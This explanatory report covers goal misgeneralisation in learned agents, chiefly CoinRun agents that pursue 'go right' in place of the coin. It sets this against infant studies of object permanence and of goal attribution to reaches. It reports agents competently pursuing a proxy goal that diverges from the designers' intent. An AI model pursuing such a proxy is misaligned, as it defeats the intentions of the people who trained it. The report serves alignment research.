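# Do learned agents attach their goals to objects or to surface features?

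## Learned agents, rewards and goals

CoinRun is a simple platform video game that researchers use to study how artificial agents learn. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies, and earns its only reward, 10 points, when it touches a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of the game in which the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent could earn the same reward on all 100,000 training levels by following either "get the coin" or "go right", so researchers could not tell from its score which rule it had learned.

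The two rules produce different behaviour only when somebody moves the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, their agents mostly ignored it and continued quite skilfully to the end of the level. Describing what such an agent was pursuing requires a few terms, most of which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error at earning a numerical score.

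### Observations, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in time steps. At each step the agent receives an *observation* (in CoinRun, the current image of the screen) and takes an *action*, such as a jump. The environment then returns a new observation and a *reward*, a single number. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing actions based on observations, usually by giving each available action a probability. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

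"More reward" means more over the long run. The quantity that training tries to increase is the *discounted return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Langosco and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a 10-point coin adds about 9.1 to the return at the start of the level if the agent reaches it on its hundredth step, and about 7.4 if the agent reaches it on its three-hundredth.

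A *value function* gives the return to expect from a situation $s$ if the agent goes on following its policy: $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Many agents, the CoinRun ones included, learn an estimate $\hat v$ of this function alongside the policy. The policy network is then the *actor* and the value network is the *critic*. In the simplest scheme, each step produces an error

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(S_t),$$

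which is positive when things turned out better than the critic had estimated. A positive error makes the actor's latest action more probable in that situation, and a negative one makes it less probable. The same error corrects the critic.

The critic shapes the actor during training, but the trained agent chooses its actions using the actor alone. A critic that assigns high value to coins therefore would not prove that the agent pursues coins. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned two different substitutes for the coin.

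### Pixels, memory and models

An agent playing CoinRun doesn't receive a coin as a distinct object, as a person watching might see it, but an array of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the intensities of red, green and blue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Each observation was an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. The images came with no list of objects, no label marking which numbers belonged to the goal, and nothing linking a red patch in one image to the red patch in the next. The network has to learn any such grouping during training, unless its designer builds in a structure for it, such as "slots" meant to hold one object each.

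In a simple gridworld, a board of squares, the agent's input may be just four numbers: its own row and column, and the goal's row and column. The designer has already picked out the goal in this input, and the agent cannot use colour or shape as a proxy for it because the input contains neither.

Agents also differ in what they remember from one step to the next. The CoinRun agents remember nothing, because their action probabilities depend only on the current image. If the coin slid behind a wall and the screen then looked exactly like a level with no coin, a memoryless agent would have to behave as it would if there were no coin. It might still run to where coins usually are, but it could not be looking for this one. Some designers feed the network the last few images together, which is enough to reveal motion. Others use a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to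 step and so could retain information about an object that has gone out of view. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given network does this.

An agent can also have a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next, often given its actions. The agent can use it to compare possible actions before taking one. But better predictions do not give the agent a better goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the environment and a learned model of reward. If the reward model has a systematic bias, improving the environment model only makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

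Besides game-playing agents, this report covers two newer kinds of system. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It typically converts the image into a series of vectors and feeds them to a language model along with the words. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy, usually built on a VLM, that turns camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the plate") into movements. Many VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without any reward. The coin problem still arises, because if the cup stood in the same spot in every demonstration, reaching for the cup and reaching for that spot fit the recordings equally well.

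### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets. Moving the coin is one example, and changing how the environment responds to actions is another. After a shift, an agent may stop acting capably and, for example, get stuck or run into enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalisation. They distinguish it from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise some reward $R'$ other than the reward $R$ it trained on. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective.

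"Appears to optimise" needs a stricter definition, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour. The formal definition borrows a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). *Agents and Devices* compares describing a system as a *device*, by a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an *agent*, by a goal that it acts to achieve. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws give the curve of its path, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is simpler to describe as an agent, because a device description would be a vast list of weights, while "it wants to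 win at Go" is only six words.

Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what a system did in an environment. Langosco and colleagues define an agent mixture and a device mixture:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that the fixed rule $d$ would. The two $\eta$ terms are prior weights over possible goals and possible rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the changed environment is low and, on average over the trajectories it produces there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal $R$ given the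 trajectory, which is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

The researchers tried the definition on a 20-by-20 gridworld. One set of trajectories went straight to the goal's former square after the goal had moved. Their negative log-probability (lower means a better fit) was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so the test classed them firmly as goal-directed. Another set wandered at random until it happened on a memorised path. It scored 72 under the agent mixture and 69 under the device mixture, and the probability of "agent" was about 0.07. The researchers scripted these trajectories instead of taking them from trained networks, so this confirms only that the test sorts clear cases correctly. In a game like CoinRun the calculation quickly becomes intractable, so experimenters propose a plausible goal and look for situations in which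 a rival goal would lead the agent elsewhere.

The test is also limited to goals that someone has listed as candidates, which matters a good deal for objects. In the gridworld, the candidates were every accessible square, plus the true goal wherever it was. "Anything yellow" was not a candidate because nothing in that world had a colour.

### Why correct rewards leave the goal open

A reward that is right in every training level can still fail to single out one goal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different predictors that score equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They liken it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The coin case makes a toy version. Suppose a network predicts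 the reward at a spot by adding $w_{\text{coin}}$ if a coin is there and $w_{\text{end}}$ if the level ends there. When the coin always lies at the end, training fixes only the sum:

$$w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{end}} = 10$$

The pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all predict every training reward perfectly. When the coin is in the middle of the level, they predict rewards of 10, 0 and 5, respectively, at its location.

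D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models with matching scores on ordinary test data behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. The researchers call this problem underspecification and distinguish it from cases where relying on a misleading feature improves the training score. For example, a skin-lesion classifier learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. CoinRun is a case of underspecification, because an agent that sought coins would have scored just as well in training as one that ran right.

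But Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralisation in CoinRun across several random seeds, so it was not due to chance. Something in the network or the training algorithm favours one solution over the other, which is usually called an *inductive bias*. They expect the bias to favour a *proxy*, something correlated with the intended goal in training, when the proxy depends on simpler features or offers more frequent feedback.

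They also list two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) states nearly the opposite of the first condition, that the training environment is not diverse enough. The two statements are compatible because they refer to different kinds of diversity. CoinRun's training levels varied greatly in layout, which built skill, but the coin's position relative to the end of the level never varied. Varying that position would have separated the two goals.

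Even the right kind of variety may not be enough if there is too little of it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training sets in which a share $\alpha$ of levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. They scale returns to run from 0 to 1 and assume that training can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy meets this training standard yet pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. This is possible because ignoring the true goal in, for example, 1% of levels lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The theorem doesn't establish which policy training will find.

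### Reward, intention and goal

The trained CoinRun agent's policy takes in images but no reward, so the agent plays exactly as before if the reward is switched off after training. "Its goal is to maximise reward", a common way to describe a reinforcement-learning agent, is therefore a poor description of this trained agent, although it does describe the training problem.

The *reward signal* is the number that the environment returns, such as 10 for touching the coin. The designer's *intention* is what the people who wrote the reward wanted. The agent's *goal* is what its behaviour is reliably directed at, including in situations it did not train on. When the reward fails to capture the intention, the fault is *goal misspecification*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to show that misgeneralisation is a different fault. The reward was correct,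 since the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin, but the agent still learned to go to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the same point about learning systems in general in *Goal Misgeneralization*. A system can have both faults at once.

"Goal" in this sense describes behaviour and implies no wish or feeling. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stricter definition, under which the network must represent the goal internally, and behaviour alone may not establish that it does. Attributing a goal in the behavioural sense is still a claim that could be false, because an agent might behave inconsistently in new situations. Brown and Young trained agents in mazes with one rewarded object, then offered them pairs of objects, a choice that training had not constrained. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice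 in about nine out of ten pairs that were not used to fit the scores.

The goal "get the coin" is vague about what the agent pursues. An agent that had learned it might head for any round yellow patch, for any coin, or for one particular coin, which it would keep pursuing behind a wall or after somebody had painted it blue. In training, all of these goals bring the agent to the same spot, and so does "go right". An agent's *goal attachment* is the thing whose movement or change redirects its pursuit. A persistent object is a bounded thing that the agent represents as the same individual through movement, concealment and changes of appearance. Do learned agents attach their goals to persistent objects, or to the places and surface features that happened to accompany those objects in training? If a designer builds objects into an agent's internal code, do its goals then follow the objects,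 and hold up better when the environment changes?

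## How infants represent persistent objects

Psychologists have studied the representation of persistent objects most closely in human infants. An infant cannot report what it sees, and for most of its first year it doesn't search for a hidden toy. Researchers therefore had to devise tests that separate an infant's representation of an object from its response to the object's colour, shape or last visible position. They later adapted some of these tests for artificial systems.

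### Paths, boundaries and contact

To follow a persistent object, an infant has to work out how many distinct objects there are and which of them are the same as those seen earlier, a problem called *individuation*. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, argue that the most basic evidence for this comes from space and time. One object cannot be in two places at once, two objects cannot fill the same space, and an object moves along an unbroken path. These rules hold for any solid object, but whether a change in appearance indicates a different object depends on the kind of object. For example, a plant may be the same one after doubling in height, but a chair twice as tall as the one seen earlier is a different chair.

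The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants pick out and follow objects using a few principles. *Cohesion* means that the parts of an object stay connected as it moves, and separate objects do not merge. *Continuity* means that an object moves along one unbroken path and does not pass through other solid things. *Contact* means that lifeless objects change each other's motion only by touching. An infant could apply all three principles without knowing an object's colour.

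*Gestalt relations and object perception* summarises early evidence for cohesion from studies in which infants of three and five months saw two touching objects with different colours, textures and shapes. The infants' looking and reaching suggested that they perceived a single unit while the objects stood still or moved together, and two units once the objects moved separately.

In a study of continuity, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) found that four-month-olds used a gap in an object's path, but not its timing, to judge whether they had seen one object or two. When an object came out from behind a wide screen at the wrong moment for its speed, the infants gave no sign of inferring a second object. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment on solidity in which a screen hid a ball and a wall in its path. Infants looked longer when the screen rose to show the ball on the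 far side of the wall than when the ball had stopped on the near side. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, cite early work by Alan Leslie as a sign that infants expect an object to start moving only when another object touches it.

*Core knowledge* is the hypothesis that infants have early, specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Stahl and Feigenson (2017) note in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* that researchers can sometimes observe such knowledge in newborns. The hypothesis covers both what infants represent and where the representations come from, but most of the experiments test only the claim about what infants represent.

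### The rotating screen

Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the field for much of the twentieth century, held that young infants lack *object permanence*, the representation of an object as still existing in a particular place while it is out of sight. When he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants under about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Baillargeon and her colleagues suspected that these infants could not chain two actions together, so they designed a test that required only looking.

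The test is the best-known example of the *violation-of-expectation* method, in which researchers infer what a subject expects by checking whether an impossible event surprises it more than a matched possible one. With infants, they usually treat longer looking as the sign of surprise.

Baillargeon and colleagues first *habituated* 21 infants, on average five months and 12 days old, to a moving screen, showing it to them until their interest declined. The wooden screen rose from the floor of a small stage and swung away from the infant through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, then swung back, repeatedly. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds in a row, or after 120 seconds of looking. Trials continued until the infant's looking time over three successive trials was at most half its looking time over the first three, which took an average of 7.35 trials.

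An experimenter then placed a bright yellow box behind the screen, in its path, and let the infant see it. The infant next watched six test trials, which alternated between a possible and an impossible event. In the possible event, the screen rose through 120 degrees, hiding the box on the way, then touched the box and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box where it had been. The experimenters produced this illusion with a one-way mirror, which let them switch the infant's view between two stages that were identical except that only one held the box.

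The infants looked longer at the impossible 180-degree swing than at the shorter one on all three pairs of trials, and a difference that large would be very unlikely by chance ($F(1,83) = 13.66$, $p = 0.0004$). If the hidden box had no longer existed for them, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing, because it was new and they had already grown tired of the 180-degree swing. To check whether infants simply prefer watching a full swing, the researchers repeated the procedure with 22 other infants, placing the box beside the screen's path so that neither swing was impossible. These infants showed no overall preference ($F(1,88) = 0.67$, $p = 0.42$), although those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair.

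If the researchers' interpretation is right, five-month-olds represented the box as solid and in a particular place for at least the three seconds between when it disappeared and when the screen reached it. In Baillargeon (1987), *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, the same effect appeared at four and a half months, and at three and a half months in infants who habituated quickly. But remembering that something solid was there would have been enough to make the full swing surprising, so the infants did not need to remember that the box was yellow or had red stars.

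### Counting by path and counting by appearance

Xu and Carey asked what information infants use to decide how many objects are behind a screen. In their first experiment, ten-month-olds faced two screens with a gap between them. A toy duck came out at the far left and went back, then an identical duck came out at the far right and went back. Nothing crossed the gap. The experimenter then turned the screens aside to reveal either two ducks or one. Because the ducks looked the same, infants could only use the break in the path to work out that there were two. The 12 infants who saw this kind of event looked for 9.3 seconds at a single object and 7.5 seconds at two. In earlier baseline trials, they had looked slightly longer at two.

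The second experiment used one wide screen and two different objects. A yellow rubber duck came out on the left and went back, then a white foam ball did the same on the right, and this was repeated several times. An adult concludes that there are two things behind the screen. The table gives the infants' mean looking times when the screen was removed. The 12-month-olds come from a later experiment with familiar objects (a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book). Xu and Carey also ran that experiment with a new group of ten-month-olds.

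| Age and toys | What infants saw first | One object revealed | Two objects revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, toys | Nothing (baseline) | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |
| 10 months, toys | Two different toys, one at a time | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| 10 months, toys | Both toys together, then one at a time | 6.7 s | 6.8 s |
| 10 months, familiar things | Two different things, one at a time | 6.9 s | 10.7 s |
| 12 months, familiar things | Nothing (baseline) | 8.1 s | 11.5 s |
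| 12 months, familiar things | Two different things, one at a time | 8.7 s | 7.7 s |

In baseline trials, infants preferred looking at two different toys over one. Infants who expect two objects should be surprised to see only one, which should reduce this preference. At ten months, the preference shrank only when infants had first seen both toys at the same time. The large difference between a duck and a ball had no measurable effect. By 12 months, the difference between a bottle and a ball was enough to reduce the preference.

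Xu and Carey tested whether the ten-month-olds had failed because they hadn't noticed what the toys looked like. They left each toy in view until the infant looked away. Infants who saw a duck every time soon lost interest, while those who saw a duck and a ball alternately did not, so they had noticed the difference. The ten-month-olds had failed because they did not infer from this difference that there were two objects.

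Younger infants can draw the inference if the task is simpler. In Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), *Object individuation in young infants*, the screen stayed in place. A ball went behind one edge, a box came out at the other, and the sequence then ran in reverse. Some infants saw a screen wide enough to hide both objects, and others saw one that was too narrow. Infants aged four and a half months looked longer at the ball and box when the screen was narrow. The change in appearance was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. A preference for narrow screens cannot explain it either, because infants who saw a ball come out at both edges looked equally long with either screen. The infants who saw the ball and box seem to have inferred that there were two objects and worked out that both would not fit behind the narrow screen.

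Wilcox and Baillargeon attribute the conflict with Xu and Carey to the removal of the screen, which creates a second event that the infant has to compare with its memory of the first. With the screen in place, the infant only has to judge whether one continuous event makes sense. If they are right, the ten-month-olds failed at least partly because the comparison was difficult, rather than because they couldn't tell objects apart by appearance.

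Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, used the narrow-screen task to test which features infants use to tell objects apart, changing one at a time. Infants of four and a half months responded as if there were two objects when a green ball became a green box, or when only the size changed. They did not use pattern until seven and a half months, or colour until eleven and a half. Poor eyesight is an unlikely explanation, because infants can distinguish colours and patterns by about two months. Wilcox suggests that infants may get little practice in using colour to reason about events, because a ball's colour, unlike its size, does not affect whether it fits through an opening.

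Her groups were small, with seven infants in each condition of the shape experiment, and the exact ages probably depend on the task. In other work she reviews, infants of four and a half months used differences in appearance to separate a yellow cylinder from a blue box when both stuck out from behind a screen. This fits poorly with the earlier evidence that infants of this age rely on motion alone.

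### An object without its features

Infants can also remember an object while forgetting what it looked like. In *A memory span of one?* (2005), Káldy and Leslie hid two differently shaped objects, one after the other, behind separate screens. At six and a half months, infants remembered the shape of only the last object hidden. Seeing the second object hidden seemed to erase their memory of the first object's shape.

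In *What Do Infants Remember When They Forget?* (2011), Kibbe and Leslie tested whether infants who forget a hidden object's shape also forget the object itself. They hid a disk and a triangle in turn from six-month-olds, then removed the screen in front of the object hidden first to reveal that object, the other object or nothing. The infants were not surprised to see a disk in place of a triangle, but they were surprised to see an empty space. Kibbe and Leslie (2019) later summarised the finding as evidence that infants of this age can remember that the first object exists without remembering its features.

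This is the reverse of what Xu and Carey found. The six-month-olds kept track of an object whose features they had forgotten, whereas Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds registered two sets of features without inferring two objects. Psychologists call such a pattern a *double dissociation*, in which each of two abilities can fail while the other works, and usually take it as evidence that the abilities are at least partly separate. The pattern here is only loosely a double dissociation, because the two results come from infants of different ages doing different tasks. Xu and Carey's infants presumably represented an object behind the screen but did not infer a second one from the change in appearance. Wilcox and Baillargeon's much younger infants did make that inference.

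Even in this loose form, the dissociation affects what counts as evidence about an artificial agent. A network may respond reliably to every change in a coin's colour without representing which coin is which, or track a hidden coin's position while retaining nothing about its appearance. A test of whether an agent registers surface features therefore cannot substitute for a test of whether it tracks objects, or vice versa.

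### Does longer looking mean surprise?

These conclusions all assume that infants look longer because an event violated their expectations, and critics have offered other explanations since the method began. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argue that infants in the rotating-screen experiment may just have preferred a familiar movement. Infants generally prefer new things, but they often prefer to keep looking at something they have not finished taking in.

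Bogartz and colleagues put the argument into a simple model. Let $L$ be the general level of looking, $C_S$ the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, $C_B$ the effect of a change in whether a block is present, and $P$ the effect of impossibility. The model adds an effect when its condition holds and subtracts it otherwise. After habituation to a 180-degree swing with no block, the predicted looking times are

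$$\text{impossible event: } L - C_S + C_B + P, \qquad \text{possible event: } L + C_S + C_B - P.$$

The difference between them is $2(P - C_S)$, so longer looking at the impossible event shows only that $P$ is greater than $C_S$. This could be because infants were surprised by impossibility ($P > 0$), or because $P$ was zero and they preferred the familiar swing ($C_S < 0$).

To separate the two, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a full swing through the block, or a short swing up to it. They then tested every infant on all three events and on a short swing with no block. Familiarity and novelty explained the looking times, but impossibility did not. In a second experiment, 52 infants saw either three or seven familiarisation trials with no block. Those who saw three were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the argument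 predicts.

The 1985 control experiment is a partial answer. With the box out of the way, neither event was impossible, so $P$ drops out of the model and the difference in looking should be $-2C_S$. Baillargeon and colleagues found no reliable difference, which suggests that their infants had no strong preference for the familiar swing. These infants had also taken almost exactly as many trials to habituate as those in the main experiment. But a sample of 22 could easily miss a modest preference, and two laboratories got different results from similar displays, so the rotating-screen results are not enough on their own to make the case for object permanence.

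Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) point out in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* that in Baillargeon's 1987 study, the three-and-a-half-month-olds who failed to habituate looked equally long at the possible and impossible events. If infants looked longer at the impossible event because they had not finished processing the familiar one, these infants should have shown the strongest preference. Some later experiments have no familiarisation trials, so there is no familiar event for infants to prefer.

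Margoni and colleagues also describe an experiment in which infants of five and a half months watched a tall toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a high window and come out the other side without appearing in the window. The infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on either side of the screen, and then looked equally at both events, apparently because a second rabbit could explain why none appeared in the window. A critic could object that infants attend only to the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, so the window seems new only when the rabbit is tall. Margoni and colleagues consider this far-fetched, since the window was about seven times the size of the face. Baillargeon, one of the three authors, helped invent the method, and they acknowledge that their review is not neutral about theory.

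The broadest test of the novelty objection is *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. In comparisons made within each study, infants looked at an unexpected event an average of 2.1 seconds longer than at an expected one (0.29 standard deviations). They looked at an expected but visually new event an average of 1.7 seconds longer than at the last habituation trial (0.24 standard deviations).

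Kunin and colleagues found that infants' responses to unexpected events and to visual novelty vary with different factors. Infants who habituated faster responded more to visual novelty but not to unexpected events, while studies of younger infants found larger responses to unexpected events but not to novelty. This is good evidence that the method measures something besides novelty, since otherwise the same factors should affect both responses. It does not confirm every famous result about objects, because some of the studies tested reasoning about people's actions, and none were the rotating-screen, duck-and-ball or narrow-screen experiments.

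### Replication and reaching

Because the samples are small, the published effects may also be partly luck. Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence of publication bias. One test suggested that small studies with weak or negative results were missing from the literature, but another showed no such gap. After correction, the surprise effect fell to between 0.17 and 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the method. That is still reliably above zero, but an effect of that size is hard to detect with a dozen infants.

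Margoni and colleagues do not cover replication in their review, but they list many reasons why infants who hold an expectation may fail to show it, including fatigue, confusing displays, and too many or too few trials. These reasons are plausible, but they make it harder to refute the hypothesis that infants hold the expectation, because a researcher can nearly always find one of them in a failed replication. Paulus (2022) argues that psychologists should evaluate a method like any other hypothesis, and that the violation-of-expectation method does badly enough for them to stop using it. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool for infant research. Margoni and colleagues, who also defend the method, treat it as a yes-or-no test, so an infant who looks twice as long at one violation as at another is not necessarily twice as surprised.

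Piaget's original observation still stands. Young infants look longer when a hidden object vanishes, but they will not lift a cloth to get a hidden toy until months later. In 1985, Baillargeon and colleagues favoured the explanation that young infants cannot yet combine one action with another. Bogartz and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that this does not fully account for the failures. According to Margoni and colleagues, the explanation that eventually prevailed was that a young infant can keep a hidden object in mind, or carry out a two-step action to get a visible one, but cannot do both at once because the total load is too great.

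Sceptics can take the same gap as a sign that young infants have only a weak precursor of object permanence, strong enough to affect looking but too weak to guide a reach. Looking times alone cannot show whether they are right. On either account, an infant can represent a hidden object well enough to show surprise and still fail to reach for it. Research on agents' goals has to allow for the same possibility, because a goal can stay attached to a hidden object only if the representation of that object reaches the part of the system that chooses actions.

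### Built in or learned

Researchers who think object representation is partly innate point to how early it appears and how general it is. Infants apply the same expectations to unfamiliar screens, boxes and toy rabbits, and some signs of core knowledge appear in newborns. Innate principles could also make learning easier by showing infants which events need explaining. Stahl and Feigenson's work suggests that surprise helps children learn. Margoni and colleagues describe one such theory, in which a skeletal framework of principles constrains infants' reasoning from birth and infants learn the details from experience, such as when an object's height or width matters.

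Much of the evidence is as compatible with learning as with innateness. A five-month-old has spent months watching people and things disappear behind other things and reappear, and a system that learned from those regularities might form the same expectations. Margoni and colleagues concede that researchers can typically infer little about how infants acquired an expectation from finding it at a given age. Stronger evidence for innateness would have to come from newborns, or from animals raised without the relevant experience.

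The link between objects and their features seems to depend a good deal on learning. Xu and Carey noticed that infants begin to tell a bottle from a ball behind a screen at about the age they begin to understand words such as "bottle" and "ball". Parents reported that most of the 12-month-olds understood at least two of the four words for the test objects, while most of the 10-month-olds understood one or none. The two abilities may develop together without either causing the other.

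Experiments that change what infants experience provide more direct evidence. Margoni and colleagues describe a study of ten-and-a-half-month-olds, who are normally a month too young to notice anything wrong when a green ball goes behind a narrow screen and a red one comes out. Infants who had first handled both balls, one at a time, did notice. They could already see the colours, so handling the balls apparently taught them to treat colour as part of each ball's identity.

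## What a goal can be attached to

An agent that can follow a coin may not be pursuing that particular coin, just as an infant who can follow a ball behind a screen may not want that particular ball. To find out what an agent's goal is attached to, a researcher needs a list of possible targets and a test in which pursuing each one would lead to different behaviour.

Four candidates are enough for most experiments. Let $I_t$ be the image the agent sees at time $t$. Each candidate is a rule for picking out $T_t$, the set of spots the agent will head for.

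- A *place* is one spot, whatever happens to be there: $T_t = \{x^*\}$. Its position may be relative to the room (the north-east corner) or to the agent, in which case the goal is really a direction, such as "go right".
- A *surface feature* is a property that the agent could read off the current image, such as yellow: $T_t = \{x : I_t \text{ shows yellow at } x\}$.
- A *kind* is a class of objects that are alike in what they are or what they do: $T_t = \{x : \text{the object at } x \text{ is a coin}\}$. A coin is still a coin after somebody paints it blue, and a chocolate in gold foil isn't one.
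- An *individual* is a single object $o$ that the agent singled out at some earlier moment: $T_t = \{x : \text{the object at } x \text{ is } o\}$. Which object is $o$ now depends on the path it has taken since then, and a perfect copy does not count.

An agent could head for a place without looking at the image. It needs only the current image to pursue a feature, but it needs some record of the past to pursue an individual object. Pursuing a kind of object can be hard to tell apart from pursuing a feature. In a simple video game, every coin has the same few pixels, so "coin" and "round yellow patch" pick out the same spots until somebody changes the pixels.

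### Reaching for a toy

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment that separates reaching for an object from reaching for a place. Infants watched an actor reach for one of two toys, such as a bear and a ball, that sat side by side. The actor grasped the same toy each time until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. On some test trials the actor reached for the same toy in its new place, and on others she reached to the old place for the other toy.

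Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy, even though her arm moved exactly as it had before. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker effect. When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, nine-month-olds did not show this pattern. They apparently saw a person's reach, but not an object's movement, as aimed at the toy.

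The infants must have brought some of this interpretation with them, because the actor's behaviour before the switch did not require it. As Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) point out in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people’s reaches*, she had reached for the same toy, in the same place and along the same path. A researcher who has seen a CoinRun agent only on its training levels faces the same problem. Three-month-olds, who are too young to reach for things themselves, look equally long at both test events. Woo and colleagues suspected that these infants saw the reach as aimed at something but had no reason to favour the toy over the place as its goal. They tested this by varying either the toy or the place during habituation.

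| What stayed the same during habituation | Infants | Looking at a reach for a different object | Looking at a reach to a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and place | 20 | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Object only | 24 | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Place only | 24 | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Place only, with a new arm path at test | 24 | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |

Infants who had seen the actor follow one object from place to place were more surprised when he reached for a different object. Those who had seen him reach to one place for whatever was there were more surprised when he reached somewhere else. In the last row, the actor had changed seats and both test reaches took new paths, so the infants could not have learned only a movement. Overall looking times are higher in the first row because the researchers ran that experiment in the laboratory and the others over video calls. In a fifth experiment, where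 the actor's movements were passive, three-month-olds did not draw such inferences.

Woodward's switch also doesn't show whether an actor who always takes the ball wants the ball or is avoiding the bear. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants’ representations of others’ goals*, separated these explanations by keeping one object on the stage throughout and replacing the other on every trial. Sixteen seven-month-olds saw a hand repeatedly pick up the constant object. When it picked up a new object instead, they looked an average of 6.2 seconds longer than when it kept to the pattern. Another 16 saw the hand always avoid the constant object and pick up the new one. When it then picked up the constant object, these infants looked 3.5 seconds less than when it kept to the pattern. Seven-month-olds therefore seem to register what a hand approaches but not what it avoids.

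An artificial agent could easily have learned either to seek one thing or to avoid another. If it has learned to avoid red blocks, it will choose a yellow line whenever the alternative is a red block, and a researcher who never changes the alternative will conclude that it seeks yellow lines.

### This doll or any doll

Woodward's experiment shows that infants take the goal to be something about the toy, but it doesn't show whether that is the individual toy, its kind or a single feature such as fur. The bear and the ball differ in all three ways, so an infant could have used any of them to tell the toys apart.

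Adults easily infer that someone reaching for a toothbrush at the bathroom sink probably wants that particular toothbrush, while someone reaching for one in a shop would be as happy with the next one on the shelf. *Will any doll do?* (Spaepen and Spelke, 2007) uses this example to introduce six experiments on how 12-month-olds interpret a reach.

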